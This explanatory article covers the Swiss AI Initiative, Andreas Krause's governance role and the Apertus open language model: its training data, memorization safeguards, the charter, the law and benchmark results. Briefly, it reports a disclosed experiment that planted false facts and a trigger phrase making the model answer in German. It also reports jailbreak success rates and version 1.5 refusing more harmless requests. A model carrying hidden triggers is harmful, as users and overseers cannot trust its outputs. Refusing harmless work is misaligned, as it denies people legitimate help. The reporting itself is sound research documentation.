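# Andreas Krause, the Swiss AI Initiative and the open language model Apertus

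## Krause's role and how the Swiss AI Initiative is run

The Swiss AI Initiative is a research programme to build large AI models openly on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, launched it in December 2023. Its best-known product is the language model Apertus, which the two universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), the operator of Alps, released in September 2025. Andreas Krause, a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, is one of six people who vote on the initiative's strategy and on the use of its computing time. He also advised the Apertus project, which three other researchers lead.

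Krause works on machine learning for decisions under uncertainty, where a system must choose its next measurement or action with little data and mistakes can have serious consequences. One publication listed on the Swiss Data Science Center's *Andreas Krause* page is about tuning particle accelerators, where the method has to find better settings without breaching safety limits during the search. Krause was chairman of ETH Zurich's AI Center when it opened in October 2020 with 29 professors as core members, according to ELLIS's *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020). *Andreas Krause*, a profile from the science conference Falling Walls, where he served on a jury in 2022, calls him the centre's founding chairman and a co-founder of LatticeFlow, an ETH spin-off that assesses the reliability of AI systems.

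His current posts are harder to confirm because online biographies are out of date. *Prof. Andreas Krause*, an undated profile from the Bulgarian AI institute INSAIT, lists him as chair of the ETH AI Center and academic co-director of the Swiss Data Science Center. The Data Science Center now lists him among its alumni, so the co-directorship has ended and the profile is weak evidence that he still chairs the AI Center. His seat on the Swiss AI Initiative's steering committee is better documented. In July 2026 the initiative's *Organization* page listed him as a voting member for the ETH AI Center.

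### Language models and degrees of openness

A language model is a program that computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The numbers that determine these probabilities are called weights or parameters. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm goes through trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After pretraining, the model can continue a text but follows requests poorly. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using example conversations and ratings of the model's answers, until the model follows instructions and behaves roughly as its makers intend.

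Developers differ in how much of this they share. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers its developer controls, and the developer keeps the weights, code and data private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, and run or retrain it on their own machines, but they usually cannot find out what text it was trained on. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, training records and either the training data or the means to rebuild it.

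Definitions of "open source" differ somewhat. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) uses the term for the most open level and requires only information about the training data. Martin Jaggi, an EPFL professor and one of the leads of Apertus, said in an interview with the IT company ti&m that the developer must also release the data. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the Apertus technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), provides scripts that reproduce the training data, along with source code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

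The labels also fit models better than they fit companies. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a slide deck by Schlag (2026), lists Google and Mistral under both "closed" and "open-weight" because each has models of both kinds. Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at the ETH AI Center, leads Apertus with Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL. The deck counts Singapore's SEA-LION as fully open, which is generous. Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that recent SEA-LION versions are largely adaptations of open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. The SEA-LION team can be open about its own work, but it cannot disclose the original models' training data because it never had that data.

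### From the launch to Apertus

The two universities announced the initiative on 4 December 2023. They planned to use ten million GPU hours on Alps over the following 12 months, according to the launch statement, the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so a single chip would need more than 1,100 years to do that much work. In support of the project, Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, argued that science should take the lead in AI rather than leave it to a few multinationals, because only then could Switzerland guarantee independent research and its digital sovereignty. Digital sovereignty here means the country's ability to use and control important technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

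Alps came into service in 2024. That October, ETH Zurich and EPFL founded the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), a joint institute of their two AI centres, and put it in charge of the initiative. The founding statement, the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, promised the country's first national language model and divided SNAI's supervisory, management and research bodies equally between the two universities. In July 2025 the universities announced that the model was in final testing, and on 2 September they released it as Apertus. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026.

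Apertus was one part of the Swiss AI Initiative. An earlier organisation page lists the initiative's research areas, which include models for health, climate science and robotics, as well as security and human values in AI. Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag headed the "Advanced LLMs" (large language models) area. Krause sat on the steering committee and did not head any of the areas.

### Who pays

CSCS initially supplied more than ten million GPU hours. The ETH Board, which supervises ETH Zurich, EPFL and four federal research institutes, added CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028. The two universities contribute from their own budgets, and the initiative also takes outside funding, with the telecommunications company Swisscom as its strategic partner. In July 2025, the universities announced the upcoming model in the EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*, which put the initiative's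 access to Alps at over 20 million GPU hours a year.

The initiative's computing time is worth far more than its cash funding, so whoever allocates the GPU hours decides most of what it can do. Sanders and Schneier assumed a commercial price of $6 to $10 per GPU hour and valued the computing behind Apertus at between $36 million and $100 million. A bulk user might pay less, but even at $3 per GPU hour, the final training run alone would cost $18 million, while the ETH Board's grant works out to CHF 5 million a year for the entire initiative.

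### How researchers get computing time

Part of the initiative's computing time goes to outside projects through open calls. The initiative planned to distribute between 10 and 20 million GPU hours this way in 2025, and the same amount in 2026. Its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* page describes two tracks. Small projects can request up to 32,000 GPU hours at any time, and reviewers assess requests monthly. Large projects, which need more than 500,000 GPU hours, compete in two calls a year, and successful teams receive their hours for one year.

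The rules on who may lead a large project have loosened. For the spring 2025 call, the Swiss AI Initiative's guidelines required at least one scientific lead with a permanent or tenure-track post at ETH Zurich, EPFL or one of the four federal institutes. Under the rules in EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the call that closed in September 2026 accepted a main applicant from any Swiss public university or research institution if they were a professor or had a doctorate and two years of research experience. Researchers at foreign public institutions could join as co-applicants. Companies and charities could take part only as partners who did not request or use computing time.

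In 2025, successful teams could also get money for staff if they provided 50% matching funds. About CHF 2 million was available in total, with a maximum of CHF 1 million per project. The initiative also offered help from its own engineers. The 2026 rules list only computing time under funding.

Applicants submit a short declaration of intent and then a full proposal. In 2025 teams that wanted a lot of computing time had to show that their software already ran on Alps at a smaller scale. External reviewers judge the science, the team, the likely impact and whether the work can be done in a year. Two reviewers from CSCS separately check whether the project is technically ready, uses the chips efficiently and can justify its budget. In 2025 a panel organised by SNAI then assessed the proposals. Under that year's guidelines, accepted projects could get fewer hours than they had asked for, depending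 on total demand. The third large call gave out 8.5 million GPU hours, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*.

The steering committee sets the initiative's strategic direction, shapes its research areas and decides how to allocate resources. ETH Zurich and EPFL have equal voting power. In July 2026 the voting members from ETH Zurich were Krause, Ana Klimovic and Siddhartha Mishra, and those from EPFL were Bosselut, Jaggi and Pascal Frossard. Joost VandeVondele of CSCS attended as a non-voting observer. Earlier in the initiative, the committee had four voting members, Krause, Klimovic, Bosselut and Jaggi, and it also appointed the heads of the research areas.

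### Krause's documented part in Apertus

Hernández-Cano and colleagues divide everyone who worked on Apertus into three leads (Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag), a core team of 17, a much longer list of contributors, and twelve advisors. Krause is one of the advisors, as are Klimovic, the CSCS director Thomas Schulthess and two people from the law firm Vischer.

An appendix to the report divides the work into pretraining, pretraining data, post-training, evaluations and infrastructure. Krause appears only under "Project Advisors", while two other advisors, Schulthess and VandeVondele, also appear under infrastructure. The appendix does not describe what any advisor did. The report gives each team member's university but not their research group, so it does not show whether people from Krause's own group helped build the model.

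On this evidence, Krause should not be called a builder of Apertus. He probably influenced the project more through his seat on the steering committee than through his advice, because the committee votes on allotments of GPU hours and Apertus could not have existed without a very large one. The organisation page lists the committee's members but not how they voted on any particular allotment.

All four of the committee's early voting members appear in the Apertus report, two as leads and two as advisors, and in 2026 they still held four of the six votes. Some overlap between the committee and the project is hard to avoid in a small country where few people have trained models of this size, but it means that the people who divide up the computing time include those with the most to gain from a generous share for Apertus.

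### How much of Alps Apertus takes

CSCS also runs weather forecasting, climate research and conventional simulations on Alps, and scientists normally get access through a peer-reviewed programme funded by the Swiss government (CSCS, 2025). The main part of the machine has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. If all of them ran nonstop for a year, they would deliver about 94 million GPU hours, so the initiative's 20 million are roughly a fifth of that.

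Apertus used a larger share of Alps while it was in training. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final run for the 70-billion-parameter model lasted about three months and used over 6 million GPU hours, about a quarter of what the machine's GH200 chips could have supplied in that time. At its peak the run used 4,096 chips, or 38% of them, close to the figure of about 40% in a 2025 ISC conference abstract. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that the total including experiments was perhaps 10 million GPU hours, which is more than all the large projects in the third call received together.

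Work on Apertus also affected other users of Alps. Schulthess said in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that demand for a new supercomputer normally builds up over several years, but that Alps was full almost at once, and he named the pretraining of Apertus as a particular reason. CSCS can move chips between the sections of Alps that serve different communities, and Coles and colleagues report that it temporarily enlarged the share for Apertus to meet release deadlines. Because Alps was full, this presumably meant longer waits for other users. Preparing the training text also overloaded the shared storage for a while, which made it less available to others. When the project checked which websites had opted out of AI training, the traffic from CSCS looked so much like an attack that internet providers raised alarms. Blocking the centre's addresses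 would also have cut off unrelated scientific work.

Despite these costs, later AI projects can benefit from the Apertus run. It was the first time anyone had fully trained a large language model on Alps, and CSCS has since built some of the resulting improvements into its regular service.

Few public sources document criticism of the allocation. In September 2026, Swissinfo reported that Apertus uses a significant share of public computing resources and that Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, acknowledged a debate about this. The article doesn't quote any critics of the allocation or give a figure for the share, so it is unclear how strong the opposition is or which fields it comes from.

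Sanders and Schneier, who support the project, raise a related worry about accountability. Swiss public institutions pay for Apertus and run it, but its scientists have deliberately kept it largely independent of political bodies because they want to keep control of decisions about it. Citizens expect more oversight of a public water or electricity supplier. Scientific independence is a reasonable aim, and peer review often replaces political control in research funding. But the external review here applies to the open calls, which the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* describes as an addition to the initiative's core research. The steering committee itself appears to be the main check on the use of public computing time for the initiative's flagship model.

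## How Apertus was trained on open data

The team trained the first version of Apertus on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. Most of the text came from public collections such as FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), which contain cleaned-up pages from Common Crawl, a freely available archive of the web. Smaller collections supplied program code, mathematics, Wikipedia articles and translations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe five stages of pretraining for the 70-billion-parameter model. The early stages used broad web text, and the later ones more strictly selected pages, with more mathematics and code. In the 20 largest languages after English, the team first kept the top third of pages as rated by a classifier, and towards the end only the top tenth.

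### Applying opt-outs to old pages

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to state which automated crawlers may collect their content. Common Crawl follows the version of this file in place when it visits a site. Many owners began to block AI crawlers only in 2023 or later, when Common Crawl's archive already held years of their pages.

The Apertus team applied recent opt-outs to text that had already been collected. It ranked web domains by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, took the top million English and the top million non-English domains, and downloaded their robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025. If a file blocked any of eleven AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team deleted that site's content from everything collected since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

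If a site had no robots.txt file, or the team could not retrieve it, the team treated that as permission to use the site's text. Owners of smaller sites outside the two lists could not withdraw pages that Common Crawl had already collected, even if they had since blocked every AI crawler.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how respecting opt-outs affects performance. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that included the opted-out sites, and a second one on text without them. Averaged over ten benchmarks of general knowledge, the model trained without the opted-out sites scored 42.8% and the one trained with them scored 42.5%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers hardly changed the result. However, the model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims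 designed to mislead it.

Medicine was the clearest exception. When the researchers added opted-out medical sites near the end of a longer training run, the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. The score on a second test, which covers health and science claims, rose from 44.5% to 46.9%.

These results are encouraging for Apertus, but models this small may be too weak to show some losses in performance. Both scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger models lose as little. Three of the paper's seven authors also lead Apertus.

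The loss is small partly because some of the opted-out text remained in the data. Filtering reduced the share of documents containing a long word-for-word match with the New York Times only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. Robots.txt lets a website's operator opt out only that site, so a newspaper cannot use it to withdraw copies of its articles on other sites.

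### Personal data and toxic text

The filter for personal data replaces only e-mail addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with neutral markers. It does not cover names, phone numbers, home addresses or medical details. The team did not apply it to code and mathematics because it produced too many false positives there.

To remove toxic text, the team trained classifiers for nine languages and dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. It did not filter the other 1,800 or so languages for toxicity. It also exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu because it considered these educational collections clean enough. They supplied almost all of the English web text in the first stage and the last two.

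### The Goldfish loss

In ordinary pretraining, the model practises predicting every token, so if it sees the same passage many times it can end up learning it by heart. Hans, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces:

$$\text{Loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

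Here *N* is the length of the text, *x*ᵢ is its *i*-th token, and *P* is the probability that a model with weights *θ* assigns to that token given the earlier ones. *G*ᵢ is 1 if the loss includes the token and 0 if it skips it, and |*G*| is the number of tokens included. A skipped token still serves as context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict it.

During training, Apertus skips about one token in 50. A hash function selects these tokens using the 50 tokens leading up to each position. It always turns the same input into the same number, so identical copies of a passage have identical gaps, however often they appear. If the gaps moved at random, the model would be trained on every token after a few repetitions. The algorithm in the Apertus report's appendix and the report's analysis of failures both use the fixed selection, although one sentence in the report describes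 it as random for each batch.

A 500-token passage has about 10 gaps. If a model has learned the rest of the passage perfectly and guesses each gap correctly half the time, it reproduces the whole passage with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about once in 1,000 tries.

The method protects short passages much less. In an example by Hans and colleagues, the chance of reproducing 16 tokens exactly falls only from 98.41% to 75.26%. At Apertus's setting, a 50-token passage has a 36% chance of containing no gap. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5, says that the method "disables verbatim memorization of text sequences longer than 50 tokens". This overstates the protection, since many passages slightly longer than 50 tokens have one gap or none.

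### Testing for memorization

To test the method at full scale, the team added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, to the training data and repeated them up to 128 times. It later gave the trained model the beginning of a passage and had it write the next 500 tokens. The team scored these continuations with Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of the original reappears in the same order.

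Passages that the 70-billion-parameter model had seen 128 times scored 0.188 on average, and passages it had never seen scored 0.178. Giving the model as many as 5,000 tokens to start from made no difference. When the model always picked the most probable next token, it tended to fall into loops, which could have hidden memorized text, so the team repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The scores were then 0.180 for the repeated passages and 0.175 for the unseen ones.

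In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models with and without the Goldfish loss. After 128 repetitions, their ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The Goldfish models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general benchmarks.

This comparison is the best evidence that the Goldfish loss works, because nobody has trained a second 70-billion-parameter Apertus without it. It is less clear how much of Apertus's low score is due to the Goldfish loss. The small models in the Apertus report's version of the experiment were trained on only 83 billion tokens, compared with Apertus's 15 trillion, so the planted passages made up a far larger share of their training data. Apertus might have memorized less of the passages even without the Goldfish loss.

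The method fails on texts that circulate in many slightly different versions. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, all from classics that also appear all over the web, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. One extra line break is enough to change the hash, so the loss skips different parts of each version, and the model can learn from one copy what the loss skipped in another.

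These works are old enough to copy freely, but song lyrics and popular news articles also circulate in many versions. The opt-out filter misses republished articles, so both safeguards are weak against widely reproduced text.

### The training run

Pretraining of the larger model started on 2,048 of the chips in Alps and later used 4,096. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planned to train on 9 trillion tokens but extended the run to 15 trillion, which their training schedule allowed without a restart. The run was unusually stable. An invalid result forced them to return to an earlier checkpoint only once, which they blame on faulty hardware.

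Computers can calculate faster with numbers that have fewer digits, so the team switched the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers partway through training. The team reports that speed rose by about 26%, but after another 300 billion tokens the model's prediction errors increased sharply, and the team went back to 16-bit numbers from an earlier checkpoint.

The other problem may have affected the final 70-billion-parameter model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and the model's predictions then improve noticeably. The smaller Apertus model improved this way, but the larger one hardly did. The team's main explanation is that the learning rate had been too low throughout training, so the model had not yet learned all it could from the data. The team did not have time to test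 other values at full scale. If the explanation is right, the same data and computing time could have produced a better model.

A common rule of thumb for training computation is six operations per parameter per token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For Apertus, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added up the operations in each part of the network and got 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more.

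The difference matters little under the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Apertus took about two thirds of that. A model of the same size would cross the threshold after training on roughly 22 trillion tokens.

### Post-training and the Swiss AI Charter

Post-training began with about four million example requests and answers. The team accepted only collections whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use. It also excluded material under "share-alike" licences, which require people to publish adapted versions on the same terms. That ruled out text from Reddit and Stack Exchange, for example.

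This filter hurt performance more clearly than the web opt-outs did. In a trial with a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported an average loss of 5.8% across 13 benchmark scores, although the scores in their table give a figure of nearly 7%. The whole loss came from two versions of MMLU, and the other eleven scores barely changed on average. On the stricter version of MMLU, the score halved from 51% to 25%. The team accepted this loss in order to use properly licensed data.

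The next step was preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that a judge rates highly. The team used about 450,000 requests. Apertus generated ten answers to each, and several Llama and Qwen models generated others. The training method, called QRPO, turns each answer's score into a rank among Apertus's own ten answers, so an answer that scores at least as well as eight of them gets 0.8. QRPO then makes high-ranking answers more probable and low-ranking ones less probable, while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point.

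The team scored answers differently depending on the topic. Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, first sorted the requests into controversial and uncontroversial, matching human labels 73% of the time. The human labellers agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items, so the distinction is unclear even to people. For uncontroversial requests, such as technical or mathematical questions, the team used an existing scoring model trained on millions of comparisons between answers.

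For the roughly 73,000 controversial requests, the project gave Qwen3 the Swiss AI Charter and used the model to score each answer from 1 to 9 on how well it followed the Charter. The project wrote the Charter in August 2025, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Its 11 articles cover topics including accuracy, respect, harm and privacy. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the AI show no sign of self-preservation or power-seeking.

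The project also surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Leaving out neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed that chatbots should follow the principles. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article against the AI giving licensed professional advice.

The survey is weak evidence that the Charter reflects Swiss values. Few people would object to accuracy or courtesy, and respondents judged whole articles, so they may not have agreed with every clause. Under Article 7, on collective decisions, the AI should prefer local solutions and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". This is a political preference, though many Swiss people may share it, and it fits awkwardly with the same article's requirement to give neutral information. The survey also did not test whether Qwen3 applied the Charter as Swiss residents would. The initiative plans to invite wider participation in revising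 the text.

Post-training is also less open than pretraining. The team trained the base model from scratch on documented text, but for post-training it used answers and ratings from models whose makers have not disclosed their training data. An outsider can read the Charter and repeat the scoring, but cannot trace where Qwen3's political leanings came from.

### What outsiders can check

Unlike a typical open-weight model, Apertus lets a publisher search the source collections for its own articles and run the filters to see whether they stayed in the training data. Researchers can use the saved checkpoints to study when the model picked up a fact or a bias. The training logs are public, so other developers can examine the evidence that the learning rate was too low.

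The team also disclosed that it had planted false facts about Pokémon in the training data, along with a trigger phrase meant to make the model reply in German. It wanted to see whether such tampering survives post-training. Users of an open-weight model would have little chance of discovering this on their own. Even with such disclosures, few outsiders have the computing time to check the whole process by repeating it.

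### What the law requires

The EU AI Act applies to Apertus because its makers offer it in the EU. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but Apertus came out a month too late to qualify. Providers who don't publish a summary can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

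Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries should help people exercise their copyright and data protection rights. Two of them work at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, which grades the summaries. The lab gave the first Apertus summary 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness, the highest marks among the early summaries it assessed.

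Most providers do worse. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported finding 39 summaries when enforcement began in August 2026. It thought another 20 were missing, and it mostly gave Cs for transparency.

Apertus itself has since dropped to a C. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* gives the newer summary 54.24% for transparency and criticises it for giving no details about the web crawlers it declares. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers who take data from online sources must list the websites that supplied the most data.

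A good summary does not show that the training was lawful. EU copyright law generally allows text and data mining unless rights holders have reserved their rights, and robots.txt is only one way of doing so. A publisher might instead object in its terms of use, which the Apertus filter does not check. Version 1.5 includes data from as late as April 2026, but the Swiss National AI Institute still used the robots.txt list from January 2025 to remove older pages. The institute has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes commitments on opt-outs, but it has published its own code.

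Apertus's position under Swiss law is harder to judge from outside. EPFL's release statement, *Apertus* (2025), says the developers gave "due consideration" to Swiss data protection and copyright law. For a full legal assessment, the technical report refers to a 2025 paper by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer, both advisors to the project. Swiss copyright law has an exception for scientific research, but Apertus's licence also lets companies use the model commercially, and it is uncertain how far the exception would protect them. Data protection is a separate problem, since the names and phone numbers that the filter left in the training text may belong to people who never agreed to their use.

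## How well Apertus works and who uses it

When Apertus came out in September 2025, it handled many languages well for a fully open model but was weak at mathematics. The table shows 2025 results, in percent, from Hernández-Cano and colleagues for the 70-billion-parameter model after post-training. OLMo 2, the strongest fully open competitor in most of their tests, has less than half as many parameters. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 are open-weight models of about the same size as Apertus.

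| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Global-MMLU (15 languages) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
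| HarmBench (harmful answers, lower is better) | 31.9 | 22.5 | 38.8 | 10.6 |

Apertus beat OLMo 2 on regional knowledge and writing short programs but trailed it on English exam questions and mathematics. The two open-weight models were well ahead of both. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that Apertus, unlike most competitors, had not gone through reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and code. The larger Apertus model also outperformed the smaller one by less than is usual in other model families, which fits the team's suspicion that the learning rate had been too low.

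Apertus translated between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth official language, better than Llama 3.3 did.

In safety tests on HarmBench, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 10.3% of direct requests, but to 36.2% of requests that included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The team had not tried to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can train that resistance away, and left this protection to whoever deploys the model. EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter model, which is also fully open, gave harmful answers to only 8.0% of HarmBench requests overall, so Apertus could have done much better.

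### Outside tests and bias

In *Apertus tested*, a review for the German IT publisher heise, Christian Winkler tried the larger model on single prompts. Apertus got some facts about heise right and others wrong, including the founding date. It also counted two e's in "strawberry", which has one. It explained a search algorithm in excellent French and answered a message in Friulian, but in Ladin it kept repeating the same sentences. It failed to understand a simple question in Romansh, yet translated a text into Romansh well. One answer per prompt is little evidence of how often such errors happen, but the Romansh result suggests that good translation scores do not guarantee a usable conversation.

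In December 2025, Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* reported how Apertus responded to prompts written by Swissinfo journalists. When they asked it to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. For a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it described a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. Like ChatGPT, Apertus tended to describe women and gay and bisexual people in emotional terms and men in terms of competence, although it added a warning against stereotypes.

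The journalists did not say how many prompts they tried, so these are illustrations rather than a measurement. Apertus also did worse than two other models on BBQ, a standard test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. It scored 67.4% in 2025, compared with 72.0% for Llama 3.3 and 76.6% for OLMo 2. Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, told Swissinfo that the team had filtered the training data but had not specifically addressed gender inclusivity in the first version.

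### Version 1.5

For version 1.5, released in July 2026, the team trained the existing smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models now take in images and sound as well as text. Software converts a picture or recording into a series of codes, which the models read in the same way as text tokens. The models still write only text. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, a second of audio takes up 40 tokens, so an hour takes up 144,000. The model can now read 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Public AI, the organisation that offers Apertus internationally, still calls the audio feature experimental in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

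The team also added reinforcement learning, which the first version lacked. In this stage the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The table gives results in percent for the larger model and its current competitors. The team retested version 1.0, this time allowing one attempt per programming task instead of ten and judging instruction following more strictly. Version 1.0 therefore scores 46.6 on HumanEval and 65.1 on IFEval, compared with 73.0 and 75.2 in 2025.

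| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Global-MMLU | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| MATH | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 96.2 | 92.0 |

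Apertus has improved a great deal, especially at following instructions, but it remains well behind open-weight Qwen and Gemma models with less than half its parameters. Among large fully open models, it has also lost its lead in multilingual knowledge to K2-V2, which now scores 11 points higher on Global-MMLU.

The smaller Apertus model compares better. It scores 70.5% on MMLU, ahead of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at 67.1%, and its 87.1% on IFEval beats even the 84.3% of Qwen's 9-billion-parameter model. On MATH it scores 41.2%, behind OLMo 3 at 59.4% and Qwen at 71.4%. The Swiss AI Initiative calls Apertus "competitive with top open models" of the same size on its website, *Open weights, open data, open science*. That is fair for the smaller model if it is compared with fully open models, but not for the larger one.

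Users can also switch on a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, this mode raised the larger model's score from 7.0% to 21.7%. OLMo 3, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 69.1% in its own thinking mode, so a fully open model can be good at mathematics. Apertus's stricter rules on training data may account for part of the difference.

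Apertus's thinking mode doesn't work with tool calls, in which a model uses other software such as a search engine. This is a drawback for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and need both. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products on Apertus, told Swissinfo that the model was not yet as good at such tasks as other open-weight models.

Version 1.5 translates better than its predecessor into some languages and worse into others. Xu and colleagues measured translations with ChrF, which scores how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. From German into Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form of Romansh, the smaller model's score rose from 56.0 to 65.7, while the much larger Gemma 4 scored 49.3. For translation from English, its score fell from 60.2 to 47.5 for Filipino and from 50.7 to 44.2 for Kenyan Swahili.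 Its score for Serbian in Cyrillic script fell from 54.9 to 8.2, perhaps because the model now answers in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian also uses. Anyone using Apertus for a less common language has reason to test version 1.5 before switching.

The last stage of post-training raised the larger model's BBQ score from 68.1% to 80.5%, but it also made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

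### Smaller models and the next version

In June 2026 the project also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models that can run on cheaper hardware. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* describes them as a demonstration of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory.

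The official roadmap schedules Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Public AI also expects specialised models for fields such as law, climate, health and education.

### A city chatbot in Zurich

The most detailed evidence from everyday use comes from the Zurich digital agency Liip, which runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot for questions about the city. Retrieval software searches the city's official web pages for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The main version uses an OpenAI model, and a parallel version uses the larger Apertus model.

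Liip's software automatically scores each answer from 1 to 6. An answer counts as acceptable if it scores above 2, meaning that it is at least partly useful, and as good if it scores above 3. A separate measure, faithfulness, shows how closely the answer sticks to the retrieved documents. Liip reported these results for questions from real users in 2026:

| Model | Period | Answers | Acceptable | Good | Faithfulness |
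|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | January–June | 1,466 | 91.5% | 40.2% | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 25 July–14 August | 287 | 87.1% | 59.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | January–June | 3,935 | 98.7% | 70.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31 July–14 August | 216 | 99.1% | 86.6% | 0.84 |

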